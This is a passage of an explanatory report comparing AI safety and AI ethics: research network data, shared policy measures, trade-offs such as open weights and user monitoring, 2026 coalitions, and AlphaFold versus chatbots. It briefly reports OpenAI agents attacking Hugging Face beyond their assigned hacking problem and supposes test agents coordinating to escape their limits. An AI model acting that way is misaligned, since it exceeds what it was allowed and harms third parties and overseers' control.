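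The other measures show a smaller gap. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people would exist even without a divide, since academic networks tend to have a few very well-connected people.

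None of this shows that safety research has taken people away from ethics. The two fields can compete for researchers even when budgets are growing, because nobody can work full time on both. Coefficient is now limited more by staff time than by money, but its letter describes AI companies as its main competition for hires, since they can pay safety researchers millions of dollars a year.

Safety programmes also recruit from outside the field. The best-known training scheme, MATS, began as a student project with five fellows, which aimed to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. It now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work in the field full time. By November 2026, BlueDot had paid 95 people a total of about $5.7 million to move into AI safety or biosecurity. Some of these people might otherwise have studied bias, but those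 from software engineering could just as easily have built AI products.

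## Measures that serve both aims and measures that set them against each other

Apart from competing for money and staff, the two causes conflict only where a decision, such as publishing a model's weights or reading users' messages, reduces one kind of harm and makes the other worse. Many proposed rules don't have this effect because they address weaknesses in a company that can lead to either an unfair loan refusal or a rogue agent. Both can happen when outsiders can't check the system, managers don't have to report early signs of trouble, the company doesn't expect to pay for the damage, and employees who know about the problem keep quiet.

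### Four measures that work on both kinds of harm

Each of these weaknesses has a matching remedy. The examples in the table are illustrations, though several resemble real cases.

| Measure | Present harm | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | A lender's model gives people in some postcodes unfairly low scores | A new model can help a novice make a biological weapon |
| Incident reporting | A chatbot worsens mental health crises in several cities | Agents under test begin to coordinate and escape their limits |
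| Legal liability | A chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide | An AI agent shuts down a power grid |
| Whistleblower protection | Managers hide evidence that hiring software rejects older applicants | Managers skip safety tests before releasing a model |

In an independent audit, an outsider tests a system and reports to somebody who can act on the results. Auditors of a lending model need records of decisions about real applicants, while auditors of an unreleased general-purpose model need secure access to the model and perhaps a biologist. A law that requires "audits" without specifying the kind could therefore cover one and miss the other. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal under which large developers would have to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. These evaluations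 would not help a rejected loan applicant. Both kinds of audit need the same rules about who chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor who depends on a company for future business has a reason to be lenient.

Few AI safety and AI ethics researchers have worked together on measures that serve both aims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed papers that try to connect the two fields and found that 13 of the 38 from the safety side discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, compared with only 1 of the 21 from the ethics side. The numbers are small, but the gap is surprising because ethics researchers have developed many of the practical methods for auditing AI systems.

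Incident reporting rules require companies to tell a public body when something goes wrong. Regulators would then learn of some harms that the press never reports, and could connect warnings known to different people. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, different people at OpenAI knew of separate warning signs. A regulator who received reports of these signs might have seen the connection, or might have missed it. Much also depends on what companies have to report. If they must report only harms that cause at least 50 deaths, a series of suicides after chatbot conversations may never reach the threshold.

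Legal liability makes an AI company pay for the damage it causes, so it has a reason to spend on prevention as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar in expected compensation. This reason gets weaker as the possible disaster gets larger, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. After human extinction, no one would be left to claim compensation. Liability therefore works better against harms such as suicides and hospital hacks than against the worst catastrophes. Companies seem to take liability seriously. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost liability provisions before becoming law and that lobbying by the technology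 industry weakened it.

Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing employees who disclose a danger. It is useful when regulators don't know what to look for, as is often the case with unreleased models. But if a law protects only disclosures about catastrophic risk, someone who reports biased hiring software can still lose their job. Protecting both kinds of disclosure would add a few words to the law and cost very little money.

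### Where one aim can cost the other

Publishing a model's weights lets anybody download and run it. Researchers can test it for bias without the developer's permission, and people who can't afford a commercial service can adapt it to their own language. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite an argument that open weights protect users when a company changes its strategy. But the developer can't recall the files, so if someone removes the safeguards and uses the model to plan an attack, the developer can't cut off access as it could with a chatbot it hosts. Open weights can also worsen present harms, because people can remove safeguards against making fake nude pictures.

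Researchers could estimate the danger of releasing a model's weights by giving some novices an open model without safeguards and others only ordinary web access, then comparing how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. To estimate the benefit, they would need to count the faults that outsiders found only because they had the weights. Releasing a model in stages, to a few researchers first, might keep some of the benefit while leaving time to stop a wider release. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the central disagreement is about how much centralised control over AI is justified, which no experiment can settle completely.

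*Monitoring users* for dangerous requests reduces privacy, and the loss is large because plotters are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom want help with a biological weapon, and a monitoring program catches 99% of the plotters but wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000. The program would flag 99 plotters and about a million innocent people, so only about 1 in 10,000 flagged users would be dangerous. Somebody would have to read those conversations, some of them about illness or abuse, or the company would have to suspend about a million accounts without looking. Deciding whether monitoring is worthwhile requires knowing the real rate of false alarms, what happens to the people flagged, and how many plots the police would not have found otherwise. Companies hold most of this information, and an independent auditor could collect it without publishing anyone's messages.

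Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Developers can calculate this amount in advance, which makes it a convenient test for frontier models. But the test misses many systems that make decisions about people. COMPAS, the program that scored defendants, would fall far below any such threshold, and so would much of the software that helps decide who gets welfare payments or a job interview. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found papers that question the assumption behind the threshold, that "more compute equals more capability, and thus more potential harm".

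A legislature can avoid this conflict by adding a second rule for systems that make important decisions, whatever their size. But it might pass only the compute rule and consider AI dealt with. To see how much that rule misses, researchers could calculate what share of the most serious documented harms came from models above the threshold. They could also check whether models just below the threshold score much lower on tests of dangerous abilities. If they don't, the threshold is in the wrong place even for catastrophic risk.

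Under a licensing system, a developer would need official permission to build or release a powerful model. The regulator could block unsafe models, but the expense of applying might leave the market to a few rich companies. Fewer developers might be easier to supervise and might race each other less intensely. But they would also have more power over prices, customers and the government that supervises them, and a small group having sole control of very capable AI is itself one of the catastrophes people fear. Researchers could study industries that already require licences, such as aviation and medicines, to find out how many new companies entered before and after licensing, how often regulators refused applications, and whether serious accidents became rarer.

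A slowdown postpones benefits along with risks. If a year's delay costs one million people a treatment that would have saved them, the delay has to lower the chance of everyone's death by more than

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000, to save more lives than it costs. Nobody knows either number. How much developers do with the time would be good evidence about the reduction in risk, because a year in which they fix known faults is worth far more than a year in which they only wait. Evidence about the cost would come from finding out which medical advances really depend on the newest general-purpose models. A slowdown in training might do little for present harms, since existing chatbots would stay on sale. It could even increase them if companies moved staff from research to finding more customers.

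Developers train filters against harmful output on examples that people have labelled, and some companies have hired low-paid workers to read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse all day. These workers are harmed now to make other people safer, both now and later. A fair comparison would weigh the rate of psychological injury among them against the harmful outputs that their labels prevent. It would also account for how many human labels a good filter still needs, since a model can do some of the sorting. Better pay and support for the workers would reduce the conflict without weakening the filters.

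Even two safeguards can conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made a model's predictions more biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that learning is harder for a system that must be both robust (reliable when someone tampers with its data) and private than for one that must be only one of these. Developers can measure such conflicts by testing the same model for both properties before and after a change. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want systematic studies of this kind that also record who bears the harm.

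### Backing one policy for different reasons

People have proposed cooperation between the two camps since well before ChatGPT. Baum (2018) called them "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* and thought their dispute was the wrong thing to focus on. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) gave each camp a reason to read the other's work. They argued that today's policies and research directions could shape what happens much later, so those who worry about the far future should care about present decisions. People working on immediate problems could use the other camp's forecasts and plans for unexpected events. Price draws on their argument when he says that focusing on only one kind of risk handicaps us. He adds that limited budgets are a reason to work together,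 because too much specialisation wastes money.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels themselves cause trouble. When people call an issue "near-term" or "long-term", they may be referring to any of four things:

- *Capabilities*: whether the issue involves today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- *Impacts*: whether the effects come soon or far in the future.
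- *Certainty*: how well people understand the issue.
- *Extremity*: how large the harm could be.

Current AI capabilities can have long-term impacts. Today's scoring software, for example, might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such cases because neither the camp focused on present harms nor the one focused on future risks regarded them as its own, and they devoted most of their own work to these cases.

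They also show how the labels lead people to argue at cross purposes. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on that timing, and their actual disagreement was about how important and useful it was to work on the problem so early. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar case for waiting when he compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

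Clearing up misunderstandings doesn't remove real disagreements, and Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, offer a way to act despite them. They borrow the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement* from constitutional law. People agree on a particular policy and leave aside the theory that would justify it. Stix and Maas recommend this when the underlying dispute looks impossible to settle soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For AI, they suggest four areas:

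1. Norms about publishing research that people could misuse.
2. International rules on military AI.
3. Protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation.
4. Limits on hidden attempts to steer people's behaviour.

In the fourth area, two people might vote for the same law for different reasons. One might want limits because companies exploit customers' data today, and the other might fear that a future government could use the same tools to make its own values permanent.

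Stix and Maas use three historical cases to argue for unity. A public quarrel in 2003 reduced the debate on nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, geneticists agreed on shared standards at a conference in Asilomar in 1975, and scientists opposed to missile defence helped bring about a 1972 treaty limiting it. Three selected cases can't show that unity caused the successes, and the superpowers had their own reasons to sign an arms treaty. But the cases do make it plausible that politicians find it easier to ignore experts who publicly attack one another.

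Stix and Maas name three weaknesses in their own proposal. The agreement they propose is brittle because nobody has worked out its limits. It is also a stopgap, and two groups that settle quickly on policy X may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. Finally, it may be an agreement only on words, since everyone can support "responsible AI development". Stix and Maas therefore want every agreement to name a concrete policy, such as a certificate that requires three named safety tests.

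Critics of coalitions can argue that an agreement reached while writing a law may break down when the budget is set. For example, a new audit office with 100 staff might be created by a law that refers to "harmful AI", a phrase both camps accept. Someone would still have to decide how many inspectors test models for weapons knowledge and how many examine hiring software. The camps would then resume their dispute, and the one with less influence over the director would lose. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn of "false consensus", and ask whether researchers' funding sources encourage them to fight rather than cooperate.

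This objection is stronger against some measures than others. Audits and incident reporting need staff, and somebody has to divide their time between present harms and future risks. Liability and whistleblower protection mostly avoid this problem, since victims decide when to sue and employees decide what to disclose. A coalition that wants to last might do well to start with those two measures, or to write the division of staff time into the law.

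Research cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics also depends on a small number of people. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. They see opportunities for joint work on problems that the fields study under different names, such as transparency in ethics and interpretability in safety.

### The coalitions of 2026

Political campaigners have moved faster than researchers. In January 2026 a group of them met in New Orleans and drafted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which attacks a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and companions. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the declaration's backers included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, as well as progressives, unions and religious groups. Its website lists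 more than 40 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign mainly about the dangers of advanced AI.

Dawn counts 34 principles in the declaration, while the Future of Life Institute, whose chair, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate it, counts 33. The principles fall under five themes, including corporate accountability and avoiding concentration of power. The declaration has a remarkable range of supporters, but a theme such as "protecting the human experience" is the kind of wording Stix and Maas worried about, because people can endorse it and still vote against each other on every bill.

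In a more specific letter, forty organisations, including the research arm of the main American union federation, asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI laws and mentioned the risk of discrimination. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the Future of Life Institute added its name by 7 May, after the others had sent the letter. Signing late took little effort, but it meant that an organisation best known for warning about catastrophe was publicly backing a demand about present harms.

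Two offers in June tested whether such alliances could hold. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal laws on children's online safety, digital copies of people and age checks. Child-safety groups could have gained much of what they wanted while states lost their laws on catastrophic risk. The Great American AI Act offered nearly the opposite bargain. It combined twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind with the three-year freeze on state laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which names unions and consumer advocates among those who reacted. Roll Call reported that one AI safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

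In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a similar bargain in a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The next day, Bannon, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post had set off that month's panic, were due to appear together at a "pro-human" AI event, according to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026).

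On 16 September ARI (2026), whose full name is Americans for Responsible Innovation, and 19 other organisations answered with a joint letter to the Senate. The Center for AI Safety's political arm signed, and so did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology. They made three demands:

- The government, rather than AI companies, should set binding safety standards.
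- Independent audits of advanced models should be compulsory.
- Federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed.

People can support these concrete policies for quite different reasons. A consumer group may want to keep state rules on chatbots, while a safety group may want to keep SB 53.

The letter also gives the budget objection some support. Its demands are about advanced AI, and the signatories call them the minimum they would accept. They mention whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots only as other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", and don't mention discrimination. No major civil rights organisation signed. If Congress had time for only the minimum, the most direct benefit would be in preventing catastrophe, and people facing unfair hiring or lending software would have to rely on the states.

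A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general also urged Congress on 24 September to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). In October, progressive groups told candidates to commit to safety regulation or face "active, mobilized opposition", Gold reported (*Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, 2026).

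None of these coalitions had won a federal law by early December. They may have helped to prevent one they disliked, since the three main bills before Congress no longer override stronger state laws. So many people asked for the same thing that no one can tell how much any one letter contributed. Each camp had been offered a deal that would have harmed the other's interests, and neither had accepted.

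## What chatbots and narrow scientific systems contribute

The campaigners of 2026 mostly argued about who should control advanced AI. Another proposal is to build less of it and work instead on systems that each do one scientific job. This attracts both people worried about future catastrophes and people worried about present harms, since a program that predicts protein shapes seems unlikely to seize control or to worsen a user's mental health crisis.

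### Why people prefer narrow systems

The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, made the case at a conference at MIT in March 2026. MIT News' *What’s the right path for AI?* reports her complaint that "artificial intelligence" is as vague as "transportation", which covers both bicycles and rockets. She would like more bicycles. Her argument has four steps:

1. AlphaFold brought enormous benefits with a small model and a small, carefully chosen set of data.
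2. Developers could build similarly useful systems for many other problems, such as saving energy in buildings or forecasting extreme weather.
3. Chatbots need far larger models, which take much more energy, water and human labour.
4. Society can therefore have the benefits of AI without that scale.

Step 2 is the uncertain one, because one success doesn't show how many other problems the same approach would solve. Step 4 also assumes that the benefits of chatbots are small or available in other ways.

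*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, criticises the pursuit of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities (summarised under the same title by Jaiswal, 2025). They argue that engineers can test a product properly only if they know what it is for. Biologists can compare a predicted protein with the real one, but nobody can list everything that people will ask of a system meant for any task. Gebru and Torres therefore want "well-defined, well-scoped systems". Much of their paper traces the ambition to build AGI back to the eugenics movement, but the argument about testing does not depend on that history.

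Developers could reply that they can test a general-purpose model for particular uses, much as regulators approve a drug for particular diseases. But users don't limit a chatbot to the uses it was approved for. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a milder demand, that researchers name specific engineering and social goals and pursue several approaches to them.

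Others have a similar preference because they fear losing control of AI. In *Close the Gates*, Anthony Aguirre (2023), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, urges humanity not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. He notes that developers can probably train a machine to outperform people at any task they can specify precisely. According to the website for his later essay, *Keep the Future Human*, the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. In the essay's chapter on alternatives, *Engineering the future*, he supports building many other kinds of AI, provided they remain human tools.

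*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. It is less narrow than it may sound, because it might know about every branch of science. Bengio wants to remove autonomy, whereas Gebru and Torres object to unlimited scope and Hao to scale.

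### What Hassabis wanted

Demis Hassabis, AlphaFold's best-known creator, seems to be on the same side. Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* that Hassabis told the *Guardian* in August 2025 he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and ran Google DeepMind until he stepped down in August 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese history of the company.

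In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, an interview from April 2026, Abram read Demis Hassabis's remark back to him, including his wish to have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". His explanation makes the remark less useful to opponents of general-purpose AI, because he still wanted AGI to be built. He had wanted the best scientists to build it together, as physicists do at CERN, and to understand each step before taking the next, which might have taken a decade or two longer. In the meantime, narrow systems would have used the same general algorithms to find medicines and materials.

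Hassabis wanted AGI to arrive more slowly, with narrow systems providing benefits along the way. He has not given up on AGI, and in October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report.

He also told Abram that releasing chatbots early had advantages. The public can try systems that are only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, which gives society time to adjust, and millions of users find faults that a company's own testers miss. He weighed these advantages against a "ferocious" commercial race and the rivalry between the United States and China. In the *Guardian* interview, he admitted that the leading laboratories had similar systems before ChatGPT came out but were so aware of the systems' flaws that they did not foresee how much people would value them. That misjudgment is a reason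 to worry about letting experts decide which AI systems should exist.

### Four things that "narrow" can mean

AlphaFold differs from ChatGPT in at least four ways, and people who agree about AlphaFold can disagree about a system that differs from ChatGPT in only some of them. Size here means a model's number of *parameters*, also called weights.

| System | Breadth | Size | Autonomy | Typical user |
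|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | One task | 93 million | None | Biologist |
| ESM3, a protein model | Several tasks, all about proteins | 98 billion | None | Protein designer |
| Virtual Lab, chatbot models with protein tools | Very broad, used for one project | Undisclosed | Plans a project with human guidance | Biologist |
| OpenAI's agents for Navier–Stokes | Very broad, used for one problem | Undisclosed | High | Company researcher |
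| ChatGPT | Very broad | Undisclosed | Low in conversation, higher as an agent | Anyone |

In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) used ESM3, a very large biology model, to design a fluorescent protein very different from any known one. ESM3 has more than 1,000 times as many parameters as AlphaFold 2, so Hao's objection to scale may apply to it. Gebru and Torres would probably object to it less, because experiments can show whether its proteins work. It is neither general nor autonomous in Aguirre's sense, though someone might use it to design a harmful protein.

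A chatbot model can also use narrow systems. *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025) describes a team of agents running on GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. With occasional guidance from a human researcher, the agents planned a project, chose tools that included a version of AlphaFold, and designed 92 nanobodies (small fragments of antibodies). Two of these looked promising against newer variants of the coronavirus in laboratory tests. Credit for the result belongs to both the general-purpose model, which did the planning, and the narrow systems, which made the predictions.

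A general-purpose model that someone uses only for mathematics is harder to classify. Its breadth hardly matters if the worry is about wrong answers, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Breadth matters more if the worry is about control, because a broadly capable agent keeps its other abilities when it has a narrow job. In July 2026, OpenAI gave each of its agents a single hacking problem, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face instead.

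### What AlphaFold does for biologists

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a complicated shape. Reading the sequence of the chain costs a few cents, but finding its shape by experiment routinely takes months. The shape helps to show what a protein does and where a drug might attach to it. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, explains how AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence. In simplified form:

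1. A biologist enters the amino acid sequence.
2. The program searches databases of hundreds of millions of sequences for similar ones, which often belong to related proteins in other species.
3. It looks for positions that tend to change together. If two positions are far apart on the chain but a change in one usually goes with a change in the other, they are probably close together in the folded protein.
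4. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from known structures, and gives a position for the atoms along with its confidence in each part.

AlphaFold 2 was the most accurate method in a 2020 competition in which modellers predicted protein structures before the experimental answers were available. In the hardest category, it placed roughly 87% of the amino acids correctly by a demanding standard, compared with 30–50% for the winners in most of the previous decade. Across all categories, its typical error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next-best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

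Google DeepMind then predicted about 200 million structures and put them in a free database. More than three million researchers have used AlphaFold, according to *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Hassabis told Abram that his favourite example is the nuclear pore complex, a huge ring of proteins that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. Scientists worked out its structure by combining AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data. Hassabis also thinks the database is especially helpful to charities working on diseases such as Chagas disease, which drug companies neglect because most of the patients are poor.

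The number of users is a poor measure of how much more they discover. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind publicised in 2025, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures to public databases. This is encouraging because it suggests that predictions help with experiments rather than just replacing them. But ambitious laboratories may have adopted the tool sooner, and this kind of comparison can't fully rule that out.

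Biologists still have to check AlphaFold's predictions. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) found that many match experimental data remarkably well, but that even those with very high confidence scores can be wrong about how parts of a protein fit together. In their paper's title, they describe the predictions as "valuable hypotheses". Several biologists told Nielsen that they wouldn't accept a prediction on its own, but that it could save them months. Experiments have errors too. A study of 904 human proteins found that AlphaFold was usually more accurate than structures from nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard laboratory method.

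Patients have seen much less benefit so far. Knowing a protein's structure is a small part of finding a drug. The process takes about ten years, and only about a tenth of drug candidates get through all clinical trials. Hassabis said in April that some drugs AlphaFold had helped with were in trials and that he hoped to see dozens in a few years. His company, Isomorphic Labs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 to develop medicines with AI. According to 澎湃新闻, the company planned as of October to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year.

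AlphaFold's value is better estimated by counting only the structures that changed what a researcher did next, but no one knows how many did. Valuing all 200 million structures by the cost of the experiments they replace gives $20 trillion, assuming $100,000 per structure, which is at the low end of what Abram suggests an experiment used to cost. That total is meaningless because nobody would have paid to determine most of those structures.

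### Weather forecasts

Weather models are probably the best evidence that AlphaFold is not unique. A conventional forecast uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that learns from decades of past weather instead. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next one. Forty of these steps produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. GraphCast beat the leading conventional model on 90% of 1,380 measures, even though it has only about 37 million parameters.

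Weather services now use such systems every day, and the public benefits, often without knowing it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose predictions many national services rely on, began running its own AI model alongside the conventional one in February 2025. The centre reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures and better predictions of tropical cyclone paths.

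The AI weather models still depend on physics. They start from an estimate of the current weather that conventional methods produce, and they learned from records that scientists reconstructed with a physical model. They are also less reliable in some of the most dangerous conditions, because they have trouble predicting weather more extreme than anything in those records. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the leading AI models tended to underestimate record heat and wind.

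### The narrow systems that failed

Few narrow systems are as useful as AlphaFold, the example their advocates tend to cite. The COVID-19 pandemic produced hundreds of narrow medical models, and nearly all were useless. Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed models meant to diagnose the disease, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 62 papers good enough to examine in detail, none described a model fit for clinical use.

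Many of the faults came from the data. Some developers, for example, compared scans of adults with COVID-19 to scans of young children without it, so a model could score well by learning to tell adults from children. Wynants and colleagues (2020) reviewed 232 models for the *BMJ*, including simpler statistical ones, that diagnosed patients or predicted how ill they would get. They found only two promising enough to recommend for further testing.

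These models were small and had a well-defined purpose, as Hao and Gebru recommend. A defined purpose makes a fair test possible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone runs one before publishing.

Predicting that a crystal could exist is much easier than finding a useful one. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers announced that GNoME, a system for discovering materials, had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

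In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says he looks for problems with a huge number of possible solutions to search, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding met all three conditions. An average protein could take around 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and Hassabis (2024) said in his Nobel lecture that decades of experiments had supplied about 170,000 known structures. Weather forecasting has similar advantages. The pandemic models had a clear goal but very poor data, and GNoME had no simple way to measure the usefulness of its many candidates.

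AlphaFold is therefore a favourable example, and Hao's second step is too optimistic if "other problems" means most of science. But such systems may need less data than it seems. Nielsen describes tests on OpenFold, a near-copy of AlphaFold 2 with public code. When its developers retrained it on only 10,000 structures, it performed about as well as it did on the full set. With 1,000, it still slightly outperformed the first AlphaFold. These tests used a design already known to work, so they don't show that anyone could have invented AlphaFold with so little data, but they suggest that some fields with much less data could be closer to a breakthrough than they seem.

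General-purpose models may have the advantage where data are messy. Nielsen used to think AI would struggle with such problems, but he changed his mind because a model that has learned from a lot of text and code can apply patterns from one subject to another.

### What general-purpose models have added to mathematics

The most impressive scientific results of 2026 came from general-purpose systems. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

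Who deserves the credit is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents still produced the proof but contributed less of the idea than the announcement suggested. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, also with extensive help from AI, in which the speeds become infinite without any outside force.

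Other results followed quickly. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company also released a proof that a theory physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force is mathematically sound, which settles half of another famous problem. In November, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers.

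These are real contributions to knowledge, but they won't improve tomorrow's weather forecast. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), twenty-five Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solutions are only a stand-in for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want. The results of 2026 also answered questions that people had already asked, and Hassabis said in his conversation with Manyika that it is much harder to think of a question like the Riemann hypothesis than to answer a difficult one.

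Chatbots are the wrong target for some of the criticism. The Navier–Stokes agents, for example, ran on an internal model that the public could not use. Someone could consistently support using general-purpose models for research and oppose selling them as companions to teenagers.

### What ordinary users get

Chatbots mostly help people with small tasks, so their benefits are easy to overlook or exaggerate. Several experiments have measured them. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and their work scored 18% higher.

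Results from real workplaces are less dramatic. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers using the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Inexperienced workers gained the most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work dropped slightly.

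People are poor judges of how much AI tools help them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards thought the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools were far weaker than the ones programmers use now, so the slowdown is probably weak evidence of how AI tools affect programmers in 2026. But the gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured times is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask users how much time they save.

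Time saved on individual tasks may also fail to produce gains in the wider economy. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time on average. The effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average changes of more than 2%.

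Some of the clearest benefits come from places with few experts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. In some visits, a general-purpose model read the clinician's notes and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with this tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. But patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose model the clinics used.

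Much of what people value in chatbots never appears in wages or economic output, since the product is often free. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) tried to measure it by asking Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. With about 82 million adult users, that comes to

$98 × 12 × 82,000,000 ≈ $96 billion a year

and their published figure for 2024, from unrounded numbers, was $97 billion. This is a fair measure of what the products are worth to the people who use them. It leaves out costs to everyone else, such as the victims of a scam that a chatbot helped to write, and counts a user's unhealthy dependence on a chatbot as a benefit.

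There is no similar figure for AlphaFold, so nobody can say which kind of system has done more good in total. Chatbots immediately give a modest benefit to an enormous number of people, while AlphaFold gives a large benefit to a few million researchers, and most of its potential benefit to patients is still years away. If the total benefits were similar, AlphaFold, the smaller system, would provide more benefit relative to its cost, but nobody has established that they are similar.

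### Borrowed methods and borrowed money

Defenders of general-purpose AI point out that narrow systems depend on methods from other kinds of AI. AlphaFold 2 uses *attention*, a technique for working out which parts of an input are relevant to one another. Modern language models are based on the same technique. AlphaFold 3 generates structures with a method taken from image generators. ESM3 is a language model that processes proteins instead of text.

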